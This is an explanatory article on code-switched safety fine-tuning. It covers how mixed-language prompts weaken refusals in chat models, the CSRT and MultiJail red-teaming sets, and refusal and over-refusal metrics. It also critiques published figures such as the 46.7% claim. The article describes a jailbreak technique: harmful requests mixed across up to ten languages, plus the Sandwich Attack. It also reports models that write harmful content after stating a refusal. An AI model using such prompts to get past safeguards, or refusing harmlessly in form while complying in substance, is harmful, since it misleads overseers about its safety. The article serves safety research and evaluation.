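# Code-switched safety fine-tuning and refusal in lower-resource languages

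## Code-switching, refusal training and how refusals are counted

Code-switched safety fine-tuning trains a chat model to decline harmful requests using examples that include prompts mixing two or more languages. Developers train the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse requests for help with fraud or violence, for example, but they mostly use English examples. The refusals are then less reliable in languages with little training text, and even less reliable when a single request mixes languages, as Yoo, Yang and Lee found in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (2024). This method responds to that weakness.

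Researchers call languages with little available text lower-resource languages, but they disagree on the cutoff. *Code-Switching Curriculum Learning for Multilingual Transfer in LLMs* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2024) classifies Indonesian as low-resource, while *Gradual Code-Switching as Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Representational Alignment for LLMs* (Yoo, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which has the same first author, classifies it as mid-resource. Both classify Korean as mid-resource. A claim about "low-resource languages" is therefore hard to judge without a list of the languages it covers.

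### Mixing languages in ordinary speech

Code-switching means using two or more languages in one conversation or sentence. Linguists treat it as a mark of bilingual skill, as Bullock and Toribio describe in *Themes in the study of code-switching*, the opening chapter of the Cambridge handbook on the subject. Many people instead take it as a sign that the speaker commands neither language properly. Bullock and Toribio's plainest example is the title of a 1980 article by Shana Poplack, which switches mid-sentence, starting in English and ending *y termino en español* ("and I finish in Spanish"). Speakers can also switch between sentences, as when a Swahili–English speaker says *That's too much. Sina pesa* ("I don't have money").

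Code-switching follows rules. Bullock and Toribio rewrote Poplack's title to change language at every other word, beginning *Sometimes yo will empezar a oración*, and note that Spanish–English bilinguals would neither say nor accept such a sentence.

The linguist Carol Myers-Scotton's Matrix Language Frame model is one common account of the rules of code-switching. In this model, the matrix language supplies the grammar of the clause, such as its word order, and the embedded language supplies words that fit into it. *When Language Learners Code-Switch* (2025) includes conversations in which Korean learners practised spoken English with a language model. They produced phrases such as "a 자기소개서" ("a personal statement"), which has an English article and a Korean noun. English is the matrix language in this phrase.

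Here is one harmless request in five forms. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so token-level switching means changing language within a sentence.

| Form | Request |
|---|---|
| English | A friend is visiting this weekend. Please recommend a good restaurant near the station. |
| Korean | 이번 주말에 친구가 놀러 와요. 역 근처에 있는 좋은 식당을 추천해 주세요. |
| Token-level, Korean matrix | 이번 weekend에 친구가 놀러 와요. Station 근처에 있는 좋은 restaurant을 recommend해 주세요. |
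| Token-level, English matrix | A 친구 is visiting this 주말. Please recommend a good 식당 near the 역. |
| Sentence-level | 이번 주말에 친구가 놀러 와요. Please recommend a good restaurant near the station. |

In the Korean-matrix row, the verb stays at the end, as Korean requires, and Korean endings attach to English words. 에 marks the time, 을 marks the object, and 해 주세요 turns "recommend" into a polite request. The English-matrix row keeps English word order and articles around Korean nouns. In the sentence-level row, the English sentence continues the request instead of translating the Korean sentence before it. Yoo, Park and colleagues built their sentence-level training text the same way.

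The choice of matrix language affects models as well as listeners. *Lost in the Mix* (2025), a study of how well models understand mixed-language text, found that inserting English words into a sentence in another language often improved comprehension, especially for models weak in that language.

In strict usage, "code-switching" means changing languages between sentences and "code-mixing" means changing within them, as Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026) note in *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*. The safety literature mostly uses "code-switching" for both.

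Most of the mixed-language text in model experiments comes from other models, not from bilinguals. Yoo, Park and colleagues asked GPT-4o to merge pairs of matching Korean and English sentences. The merged sentences changed language 5.3 times on average, with Korean stretches of about four words and English stretches of about two. Some repeated an idea in both languages, which the researchers call untypical of human speakers, although Bullock and Toribio record bilinguals doing this for emphasis. Training a model on such text does not necessarily expose it to the kind of text bilinguals type.

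### How safety fine-tuning works

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Safety fine-tuning needs two kinds of example. One pairs a harmful prompt, such as "Write a message that tricks my grandmother into sending me her bank password", with a short refusal. The other pairs a benign prompt, such as "Write a message reminding my grandmother to change her bank password", with a helpful answer.

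The benign rows matter as much as the harmful ones because, if every row ended in a refusal, the model could fit the data perfectly by refusing everything. Rows that share words such as "grandmother" and "password" but call for different responses also make it harder for the model to fit the data by reacting to keywords.

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make the response in each training example more probable given its prompt. The loss for an example, which training reduces, is the negative logarithm of that probability. Code-switched augmentation adds examples without changing this procedure. A developer rewrites a prompt in mixed language, keeps the original refusal or helpful answer, and trains on both versions. The developer must also choose a language for the response, and the choice is not obvious because Yoo, Yang and Lee found that models tended to answer mixed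 prompts entirely in English.

Preference training uses comparisons. Each prompt comes with a better response and a worse one, and the aim is to widen the gap between them. For a harmful prompt the refusal is the better response and compliance the worse; for a benign prompt the order flips. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its loss for one pair is

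$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the better response and *y_l* the worse. π_θ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a response, and π_ref is the probability assigned by a frozen copy of the model from before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the gap.

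At the first step the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the harmful answer, with β at 1, the bracket equals log 4, σ gives 0.8, and the loss falls to about 0.22. Because the loss compares the model with its frozen copy, it depends on how the probabilities have changed since the start of training, and a refusal that was already very likely does not lower it for that reason alone.

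Pairs are expensive to collect, particularly in languages with few annotators. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only single responses with the label good or bad.

Neither loss has a term for language, and both are computed only on the prompts in the training set. If a model trained on English and mixed Korean–English prompts also starts refusing in Swahili, it does so because the same weights process all three, but the losses don't guarantee this.

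### How much of the safety data is English

For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 300 publications from the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024, discarded the 28% that were off topic, and sorted the rest by language. They found six safety papers on English alone in 2020 and one that covered any other language. In 2024 they found 118 and 35, so the gap grew from 5 papers to 83.

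Those figures count papers, which are at best a proxy for training examples. Yong and colleagues state, citing three earlier works, that most safety datasets centre on English or Chinese. They also give a count that better reflects what developers do. Of the 24 top-ranking models on Chatbot Arena (a leaderboard based on user votes) that had a system report, 20 supported many languages. Only five reported safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output) in more than one language.

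A more recent review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), narrowed about 1,500 papers to 50 and similarly concluded that the prevailing methods rest mostly on English data. Neither team counted training examples, and a developer that reports no multilingual safety training may still have done some. The description "mostly English" is well supported, but no percentage is available.

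### Attack success, refusal and over-refusal

Three rates recur in the experiments.

- The attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that draw an unsafe response. Lower is better.
- The refusal rate is the share of test prompts that draw a response containing a refusal. On harmful prompts, higher is better.
- Over-refusal is declining a harmless request. Measuring it takes a separate set of benign prompts.

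A reply can count as both a refusal and a successful attack, so the refusal rate and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%. Suppose someone asks for an email that will trick bank customers into giving up their passwords. The model replies, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with deceiving people. For awareness only, such an email might read: Dear customer, your account has been suspended", and goes on to write a complete and convincing fake. Under the rules that Yoo, Yang and Lee set, this reply scores 1 for refusal because it contains a refusal, and 1 for attack success because it gives the attacker what they wanted. Of the replies from Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, 19.7% contained both a refusal phrase and harmful content.

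An invented tally of replies to 100 harmful prompts shows the effect on the totals.

| | Contains a refusal | No refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content | 15 | 20 |
| No unsafe content | 55 | 10 |

The attack success rate is 35% and the refusal rate is 70%. They add up to more than 100% because some replies count toward both, so reporting only refusals would make this model look safer than it is. Of the ten replies in the bottom right corner, some may offer a sensible alternative, while others may answer a different question because the model misread the prompt. The attack success rate counts both kinds the same as a clean refusal. Yoo, Yang and Lee therefore added a comprehension score for whether the reply fits what the user meant.

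GPT-4o scored the responses. According to the instructions later reprinted by Yoo, Park and colleagues, it was told to give a number between 0 and 1 on each measure, so a published rate may be an average of partial scores rather than the percentage of responses that met a criterion. It was also told to give a bare refusal full marks for comprehension. This is reasonable for harmful prompts, but a model that refused every harmless prompt could also get a perfect comprehension score, so the score cannot be used to measure over-refusal.

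Over-refusal is a particular risk of code-switched safety fine-tuning. If all the code-switched prompts in a training set are harmful, the model may learn to treat code-switching itself as a reason to refuse, and may then refuse a bilingual user who asks for a restaurant recommendation in two languages. The attack success rate would still be low, because it counts only responses to harmful prompts.

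### Three kinds of evidence

Work that people cite in favour of training on mixed prompts falls into three groups, and only one of them tests the remedy.

Yoo, Yang and Lee wrote mixed-language harmful prompts, sent them to ten existing models and scored the replies, but did not train any models. Such an experiment can show that a weakness exists and roughly how large it is, but not whether adding similar prompts to the training data would fix it or how much over-refusal that would cause. Gupta and colleagues recommend putting code-mixed adversarial prompts into safety training, but the studies they cite in that passage are about attacks rather than training.

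Extra pretraining on mixed text changes the model, but the added text is unrelated to safety. Yoo, Park and colleagues trained models on a billion tokens of text mixed at the token level, then a billion mixed at the sentence level, then a billion of ordinary Korean and English. The material was translated sentence pairs and general text, and none of the sources they list is a collection of refusals. They then tested the models on many things, including harmful prompts. Any improvement on those prompts would have to come from better Korean, or from a closer link between Korean and English inside the model, since the training added no new examples of refusals.

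The remedy itself is to fine-tune on harmful and benign prompts in mixed language, each paired with the response the developer wants. Evidence for this is scarcer. Lemofouet and colleagues describe one case, a 2025 comparison by Isaac Lim and colleagues of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO for Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, which draws on Malay, Hokkien and other languages.

Prompting experiments are closely related to this work and can be mistaken for training when summarized. Yoo, Jin and colleagues (2025) placed five worked examples in the prompt, each shifting step by step from another language into English. They did not change the model's weights, and they tested knowledge, reasoning and translation, not refusal.

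### Held-out languages and held-out requests

A model that refuses the prompts it was trained on may have memorized them, so researchers test it on material kept out of the training data.

A held-out language is one that appears in the test but not in the safety data. The prompting experiment just mentioned involved no training, but it shows why held-out languages are worth testing. Its worked examples were in French, Korean or Yoruba, and the researchers also tested six languages that never appeared in them. Ordinary worked examples in the chosen language raised the accuracy of Qwen 3, an open model from Alibaba, from 68.6% to 72.0% in that language. In Swahili and Telugu, the low-resource languages outside the examples, accuracy fell slightly, from 39.4% to 38.7%. The sliding examples raised both figures, to 76.8% and 46.0%. If the researchers had tested only the language in the examples,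 both methods would have looked successful.

A held-out request is a harmful request whose content does not appear in the training set in any language. If a model is trained on an English request for a fake bank email and tested on the same request in Swahili, only the language is held out. If it is trained on mixed Korean–English prompts about email fraud and tested on a mixed Korean–English request for help forging a prescription, only the request is held out. The hardest and most informative test holds out both the language and the request.

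Training and test data are hard to separate in practice. Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had a far lower attack success rate on the mixed prompts than the other models. Yoo, Yang and Lee suspect contamination, because their prompts come largely from a public Anthropic dataset that the company probably used in training. A language described as "held out" is missing from the safety data but has usually appeared in pretraining. A mixed Swahili–English prompt is also an easier test than one entirely in Swahili, because the model is already familiar with English.

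Mixing many languages worsens the shortage of held-out languages. The prompts that Yoo, Yang and Lee wrote draw on ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. A developer who trained on prompts like those could not use any of the ten as a held-out language.

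## The 315-prompt code-switching red-teaming set

Yoo, Yang and Lee released the code-switching red-teaming (CSRT) test set in 2024 and presented the final version at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2025. The set contains 315 harmful requests, each mixing several languages. Later studies cite its scores as evidence that mixing languages weakens refusals. The scores are for ten existing chat models, so they don't show whether code-switched safety fine-tuning would help.

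### Building the prompts

The requests come from MultiJail, which Yue Deng and colleagues published in 2024. Deng's team sampled 315 prompts from English red-teaming collections, and people translated each into nine other languages. Three count as high-resource (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese), three as mid-resource (Arabic, Korean and Thai) and three as low-resource (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). Violent crime is the largest category, with 183 prompts. Other categories cover fraud, hate speech, discrimination, self-harm and misinformation, and a prompt can fall into several categories.

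Yoo, Yang and Lee gave GPT-4o all ten versions of each request and asked for a single query that switched among all ten languages. The resulting prompts contain 7.8 languages on average. English supplies about 21% of the tokens, and each of the other languages supplies between 7.5% and 10.4%. The researchers did not filter or regenerate any prompts.

A harmless request mixed in the same way might read:

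> Please 推荐 un buon nhà hàng قرب 역 สำหรับ এই wikendi.

The words are in English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali and Swahili, and together they mean "Please recommend a good restaurant near the station for this weekend."

No community talks the way these prompts are written. The instruction to GPT-4o asked for switching that respected the grammar of each language, but a sentence that changes language at almost every word has no matrix language to supply a grammar. It resembles the scrambled title that Bullock and Toribio used to show what bilinguals reject. Yoo, Yang and Lee argue that the "inherent incompleteness" of code-switched text makes the quality of the prompts a minor worry. That is reasonable for a stress test, but the prompts are a weaker basis for predicting how a model treats a Korean speaker who uses English nouns in a Korean sentence.

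### What the 2024 models did

The researchers queried the commercial models in May and June 2024. Developers have since replaced those models, so the scores describe older versions. The researchers published full results for six of the ten models. This table gives the attack success rate, in percent, for the MultiJail prompts in three single languages and for the mixed prompts. The last row gives the simple means across the six models.

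| Attack success | English | Korean | Javanese | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.4 | 16.6 | 19.0 | 29.5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 19.4 | 21.0 | 26.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3 | 13.4 | 8.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.3 | 22.5 | 28.6 | 33.6 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 20.5 | 30.2 | 41.1 | 46.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.1 | 27.4 | 37.2 | 43.2 |
| Average | 14.2 | 21.6 | 26.0 | 30.4 |

All six models gave more unsafe answers to code-switched prompts than to English ones. Five did worst on the code-switched prompts, while Claude 3 Sonnet did worst on plain Korean ones. Claude's results are hard to interpret because Anthropic may have trained it on the source prompts.

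Refusals fell much further than attack success rose.

| Refusal | English | Korean | Javanese | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98.8 | 83.6 | 59.9 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o | 99.2 | 82.5 | 67.0 | 54.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.0 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 67.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 88.3 | 48.2 | 45.1 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 94.4 | 78.7 | 61.0 | 52.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 96.9 | 72.4 | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| Average | 97.5 | 81.6 | 61.7 | 54.2 |

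GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 98.8% of the English prompts, yet 15.4% of its replies to them were judged unsafe. Only 1.2% of its replies lacked a refusal, so more than nine in ten of the unsafe replies must have contained one. Either the model often refused but still included unsafe content, or the judge (GPT-4o again) marked some refusals as unsafe. If the judge was at fault, the true English rate is lower and mixing languages increased unsafe replies by more than the table shows.

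The researchers' check on the judge can't settle this because it covered only replies to mixed prompts. One researcher graded 120 such replies by hand, and GPT-4o's verdicts agreed well with those grades, scoring 90.4 for attack success, 86.1 for refusal and 92.5 for comprehension. Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for labelling text safe or unsafe, scored 61.0 for attack success.

The comprehension scores have a different pattern.

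| Comprehension | English | Korean | Javanese | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94.2 | 86.7 | 67.9 | 65.4 |
| GPT-4o | 89.1 | 92.5 | 59.3 | 67.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 95.4 | 95.3 | 61.8 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 97.2 | 82.6 | 54.9 | 78.1 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 90.2 | 83.1 | 68.3 | 85.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 91.1 | 81.7 | 66.8 | 70.2 |
| Average | 92.8 | 87.0 | 63.2 | 74.4 |

Five of the six models understood the mixed prompts better than the Javanese ones. The researchers got a similar result with harmless questions that had known answers. Accuracy was 16 to 21 points lower on mixed versions than on English ones, but every model did better on the mixed versions than on those wholly in Bengali. This may be why mixed prompts are effective, since a model has to understand a request before it can usefully comply. Qwen 1.5 7B understood mixed prompts best and also had the highest attack success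 rate.

With only 315 prompts, a rate near 30% has a sampling error of about five points either way, which limits how finely methods can be ranked. The researchers also ran the Sandwich Attack, Bibek Upadhayay and Vahid Behzadan's method of hiding a harmful question among harmless ones in several low-resource languages. It averaged 28.0%, against 30.4% for the mixed prompts, and the gap for Qwen was less than one point. Switching languages within a sentence was clearly worse for safety than plain English, but only slightly worse than switching between sentences.

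The overall rates also hide large differences between kinds of harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave no unsafe answers to the English hate speech prompts, but 7.6% of the code-switched versions succeeded, or about three of 38 prompts. The rate rose from 2.0% to 17.1% for prompts about bias and from 18.5% to 32.1% for violent crime. Still, a developer who chose training prompts from the model's worst English categories would have missed hate speech and bias, the two categories where code-switching raised the rate most proportionally.

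### The 46.7% figure

Yoo, Yang and Lee say that their prompts achieved 46.7% more successful attacks than English ones, and call this a relative increase. Other researchers repeat the number, but it does not match the six published rows. In those rows, the average attack success rate rises from 14.2% with English prompts to 30.4% with code-switched ones, a relative increase of 114%, and every model's rate rises by at least 90%.

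The four models missing from the table are unlikely to explain the 46.7% figure. For the ten-model average unsafe rate to rise by only that much, mixed prompts must have drawn fewer unsafe answers than English ones from those four models, unless the four already gave unsafe answers to about 31% of the English prompts. The highest English rate in the table is 20.5%.

The researchers do not explain the calculation, but two of their results match it. The English average is 46.7% of the mixed average, so someone may have divided the smaller number by the larger and reported the result as an increase. Qwen's attack success rate on mixed prompts is also 46.7%. The reversed division seems the more likely source, because the claim is a comparison with English. Either way, the published headline figure understates the effect in the researchers' own data, and the rates for individual models are better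 to cite.

### More languages and scarcer languages

To find out which language mixtures work best, Yoo, Yang and Lee had GPT-4o build prompts from every combination of two, four, six, eight and ten of the ten languages. With 511 combinations for each of 315 requests, this produced 160,965 prompts. (The abstract gives 16K, which seems to be a mistake for 160K.) They tested these prompts on GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Attack success rose with the number of languages and was highest with all ten.

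They then kept the number of languages at six and varied their resource levels. English scored 0, a high-resource language 1, a mid-resource language 2 and a low-resource language 3, so the total for six languages could range from 7 to 15. Attack success rose with the total.

The scoring complicates this second result. A total of 7 is possible only if the mixture includes English and all three high-resource languages, and a total of 15 only if it includes none of the four. Prompts in scarcer languages therefore also contain less English, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. If the absence of English is the problem, mixtures of two well-resourced languages, such as Chinese and Italian, belong in the training data too.

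The researchers suggest that a model's safety depends on its command of the language, so disrupting the language also weakens safety. The average attack success rates fit this explanation, at 14.2% in English, 17.0% in Chinese, 21.6% in Korean and 26.0% in Javanese. But GPT-4o understood the Korean prompts slightly better than the English ones and still gave more unsafe answers in Korean, so poor understanding can't fully explain the results.

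Languages with little text on the web probably also get few safety examples. The ranking by resources could therefore reflect a model's general skill in a language, the amount of refusal training in it, or both. If the problem is general skill, more ordinary text should help, and the Korean–English pretraining by Yoo, Park and colleagues is relevant to that. A shortage of refusal training would instead require developers to add harmful prompts paired with refusals. CSRT can't be used to separate these explanations because it only compares languages within finished models.

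### Machine translation makes milder prompts

MultiJail needed human translators for nine languages, and few developers would pay for that across thousands of training examples. Yoo, Yang and Lee used a cheaper method, in which a language model received only the English request, translated it into the other nine languages, and merged the ten versions into one.

The cheaper prompts were still more effective attacks than plain English, but less effective than the more expensive ones. On average across the six models, attack success fell from 30.4% to 26.2%, refusals rose from 54.2% to 61.6%, and comprehension rose from 74.4% to 84.7%. Among the commercial models, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the largest drop in attack success, from 29.5% to 22.7%.

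The researchers suppose that the machine translations used formal, direct words that models easily recognise as harmful, whereas the human translators used slang and indirect phrases. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The instruction for the machine translations also asked for every token to be in a different language from the others, so the two versions may differ in how they mix languages as well as in vocabulary.

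Generating safety data this way will likely produce a training set of blunt requests. A model can learn to refuse those from a few obvious words and then fail to refuse the same request in the slang a native speaker would use. The error would be hard to notice if the test prompts came from the same pipeline, because they would be blunt too. The remedy is a test set that people wrote or translated, even if machines produced all the training data.

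Mixing languages can also change what a prompt asks for. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (October 2026) pointed out in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* that a model asked to compose mixed prompts, as GPT-4o was for CSRT, may alter wording beyond the translation. They instead used ordinary machine translation to fill slots in a fixed English template, then had a language model check each result. It rated 270 of 3,355 prompts as having lost the original intent, but its ratings were unreliable, since it also rejected 24 unaltered English prompts. Yoo, Yang and Lee did not filter their prompts. Garbled prompts only add noise to a test set, but if they were paired with refusals in a training set, the model would learn to refuse requests that are no longer harmful.

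### Why the test set should stay a test set

The simplest way to carry out the remedy would be to train on the 315 prompts paired with refusals, but the resulting model's CSRT score would mean very little. Splitting the set doesn't help much. If a developer trained on 200 prompts and tested on the other 115, the sampling error on a rate near 30% would grow to more than eight points either way, which is larger than many plausible improvements.

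CSRT and MultiJail contain the same 315 requests, so a model trained on MultiJail in any language has already seen the content of CSRT's mixed-language prompts. Most of the English originals are also public, so any developer can use them for safety training. If a model has seen many of the requests but none of the mixed prompts, CSRT can test whether its refusals carry over to mixed language, but not whether it refuses requests it hasn't seen.

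### Newer models on mixed prompts

Experiments from 2026 find the weakness in newer models too, though its size varies widely. In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) tested nine models that accept spoken input. They took 100 harmful prompts from an existing English benchmark, translated them into French, German, Italian and Spanish, and had GPT-4o replace roughly half the words with words from a second language. Native speakers checked the results before a speech synthesizer read them aloud. Each prompt mixes two languages, one of which supplies the grammar, so these prompts are much closer to bilingual speech than CSRT's.

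The researchers classified every reply as a refusal, a deflection (an irrelevant answer) or a successful attack, so the categories, unlike those in CSRT, cannot overlap. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks for five of the models and the mean for all nine.

| Successful attacks | One language | English + another | Two non-English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.7 | 2.6 | 7.9 |
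| GPT-4o | 6.8 | 7.8 | 16.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 24.2 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| Voxtral Small | 46.8 | 47.8 | 49.8 |
| SALMoNN | 24.8 | 19.5 | 10.7 |
| Mean of nine | 16.4 | 17.0 | 20.9 |

Ceccatelli and colleagues report that models consistently do worse on mixtures containing English than on single languages, and worst on mixtures without English. The gap between the two kinds of mixture is well supported, since eight of the nine models refused less often when the mixture contained no English. The evidence that English mixtures are worse than single languages is weak. The mean rose by only 0.6 points when English was in the mixture, and three of the nine models did slightly or clearly better. The single-language results also include English, where models were usually safest, so some of the gap between single languages and non-English mixtures comes from the absence of English rather than from mixing.

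All five languages have plenty of text online, so the weakness appears even without lower-resource languages. This agrees with the reading of CSRT in which the absence of English matters in its own right. It also suggests that a developer who added only prompts mixing English with one other language to the safety data would be training on the mixtures these models already handled best. The experiment involved no training, so it does not show whether refusal learned from those prompts would extend to mixtures left out of training, such as German–Italian.

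Which part of the sentence changes language can also matter. Zhou and colleagues split each harmful request into the part that asks (such as "write a script that can") and the part that names the harmful act, then translated one or the other into Chinese or Spanish and kept the rest in English. They tested 190 requests in both arrangements. For Mistral Small 4, swapping which part was in Spanish changed the refusal rate by 13.7 points (95% interval 8.4 to 18.9). For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, three of the four swaps changed it by about 5 points, which was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. For GPT-5.4-mini, it changed by no more than 2 points.

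A single attack success rate for "Spanish–English prompts" can therefore hide quite different behaviour, and so can a training set whose generator always translates the same part of the sentence. The Mistral result came from an exploratory extension of the study, so it needs repeating before anyone designs data around it.

Attack success can also be low because a model is confused by the prompts, rather than because it refuses them. In Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a volunteer team generated mixed English–Hindi and English–Romanian prompts from recent news, so the prompts were unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data. They tested Tiny Aya, Cohere's openly available multilingual model, as released. A test that checked only for harmful replies would have scored it 96% safe, but only 66% of the replies were real refusals. In about 30%, the model was confused, for instance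 answering in the wrong language or treating the prompt as something to translate.

Stronger models still lose some accuracy on mixed text. In *Indi-RomCoM*, Das, Parmar and colleagues (2026) tested models on seven tasks, including mathematics, sentiment analysis and toxicity detection, written in English mixed with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil. All the text was in Latin letters, as many Indians type on their phones. At the heaviest level of mixing, average accuracy fell from 68.7% in English to 61.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 61.4% to 54.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most of the drop appeared at the lightest level, and adding more words from the other language lowered accuracy by only about two more points.

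These scores measure how accurately models do tasks and don't directly measure refusal. The closest task to safety is toxicity detection, where most models scored below 50%. That is no better than guessing between toxic and non-toxic, but the researchers counted a label as right only if it matched exactly, so badly formatted answers may partly account for the low scores. Their results also list identical scores for three different models, so at least some of those rows must be wrong.

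Das and colleagues also fine-tuned two small Llama models on prompts at the middle level of mixing, and both then gave exactly the expected answer about 86% of the time. Before fine-tuning, the larger model averaged 47.8% accuracy at that level, although the two figures may not use the same scoring. The training examples covered all four languages and all seven tasks, so no language or task was held out, and they taught the models to solve tasks rather than to refuse harmful requests.

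## Korean after a code-switching curriculum

Yoo, Park and colleagues used Korean–English pretraining to test whether better language skill alone can improve refusals. Their model scored 72.8% for refusal on harmful Korean prompts, compared with 71.5% for a copy trained further on ordinary Korean and English text. The researchers concluded that their method can make multilingual models safer. Korean knowledge improved greatly in the same experiment, but the safety gains are small enough to be due to chance.

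### Three phases of text

The researchers call the method code-switching curriculum learning, or CSCL. In machine learning, a curriculum is an order for the training data, usually from easy to hard. This one imitates how people learn a second language. They often start by mixing its words into sentences they already know how to build, then manage whole sentences, and eventually use it on its own. In the main experiment, each phase has about a billion tokens.

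| Phase | Text | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Korean and English mixed within sentences | GPT-4o merges pairs of matching sentences |
| 2 | Korean and English sentences in alternation | Similar pairs, keeping one language from each |
| 3 | Korean text and English text, unmixed | AI Hub (a Korean data platform) and Dolma (an open English collection) |

One phase-1 sentence, from a talk about preschool, reads *오늘 talk에서는 a different idea를 말씀드리려고 합니다* ("In today's talk I would like to present a different idea"). None of the sources is a collection of refusals, but much of the paired text comes from web pages, so it may include a few refusals.

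The comparison model continued training on unmixed Korean and English text only. On K-MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in Korean, the 7-billion-parameter curriculum model scored 54.1% and the comparison model 49.8%. The gap was wider for the 1.5-billion-parameter versions, which scored 39.1% and 29.0%. Guessing would score 25%, so the smaller comparison model did only slightly better than chance.

Most of that gain came from the mixed text rather than the order of the phases. When the researchers shuffled all three kinds of text, the small model scored 38.5%, only 0.6 points below its score with the curriculum. It scored 37.8% with phase-1 text alone. The safety test did not include a shuffled model, so even a clear improvement there would not show that the curriculum itself caused it.

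Crudely mixed text can also work. The researchers replaced GPT-4o's sentences with Korean ones in which a program had swapped random nouns for English words from a dictionary. Accuracy on a Korean translation of MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, was 49.3%, compared with 49.4% with GPT-4o's text and 38.9% for the ordinary model. This is encouraging for languages that GPT-4o writes badly, provided a dictionary exists. Which language supplied the grammar mattered more. Accuracy was 43.6% with English grammar and Korean insertions.

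### The safety results

For the safety test, the researchers sent both 1.5-billion-parameter models the MultiJail requests in English and Korean, along with CSRT-style versions mixing the two languages. GPT-4o scored the replies under the CSRT rules. The table gives their published percentages and adds the change and its margin of error, which they did not publish. The margin is half the width of a 95% confidence interval and assumes 315 prompts per row and yes-or-no scores.

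| | Ordinary | Curriculum | Change | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, English | 26.3 | 27.0 | +0.7 | ±6.9 |
| Attack success, Korean | 34.8 | 34.1 | −0.7 | ±7.4 |
| Attack success, mixed | 38.6 | 35.2 | −3.4 | ±7.5 |
| Refusal, English | 82.0 | 82.4 | +0.4 | ±6.0 |
| Refusal, Korean | 71.5 | 72.8 | +1.3 | ±7.0 |
| Refusal, mixed | 68.2 | 70.1 | +1.9 | ±7.2 |
| Comprehension, English | 90.1 | 90.4 | +0.3 | ±4.6 |
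| Comprehension, Korean | 84.7 | 86.7 | +2.0 | ±5.5 |
| Comprehension, mixed | 80.3 | 85.4 | +5.1 | ±5.9 |

Every margin is larger than the change beside it. Eight of the nine changes favour the curriculum, but the nine results are not independent, because the same requests appear in all three languages and the judge gave each reply all three scores. If the curriculum model happened to handle a few requests better, several rows would improve together.

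Accounting for such repetition can nearly double the standard error, as Miller (2024) shows in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. On a test of 250 maths problems, translated to make 2,500 questions in all, the standard error was 0.86 points when the questions were treated as independent and 1.62 when translations of the same problem were grouped.

The researchers also claim more broadly that CSCL weakens the link between how much text a language has and how safely a model behaves in it. The gap between Korean and English is the most direct measure of that link. Attack success was 8.5 points higher in Korean than in English for the ordinary model and 7.1 points higher for the curriculum model. Half of this narrowing came from Korean getting safer and half from English getting less safe. The gap in refusal fell from 10.5 points to 9.6. Even if every figure in the table were exact, the curriculum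 would have left most of the gap in place.

The largest improvements are on mixed prompts, which are also the test prompts most similar to the training text. GPT-4o wrote both, and the researchers generated their training sentences with a slightly modified version of the CSRT instruction. A model trained on a billion tokens of GPT-4o's Korean–English style has an advantage on test prompts in that style. It might do less well on mixed prompts written by bilingual people.

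The researchers ran the safety test only for Korean. They repeated the knowledge tests for Japanese and Indonesian, and accuracy on the translated MMLU rose from 50.1% to 54.3% in Japanese and from 32.6% to 40.5% in Indonesian. They recommend the method for low-resource languages. The Indonesian result supports this for knowledge, but the Korean result doesn't support it for safety, because they classify Korean as mid-resource. The harmful requests were probably new to the training text, but neither language was held out, so the experiment can't show whether any gain would reach a third language. The researchers say that languages such as Javanese and Hausa need further study.

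### What 315 prompts can detect

The researchers don't report how many prompts they used. Assuming they used 315, the number of requests in each of MultiJail and CSRT, the 1.3-point gain in Korean refusal is about four prompts.

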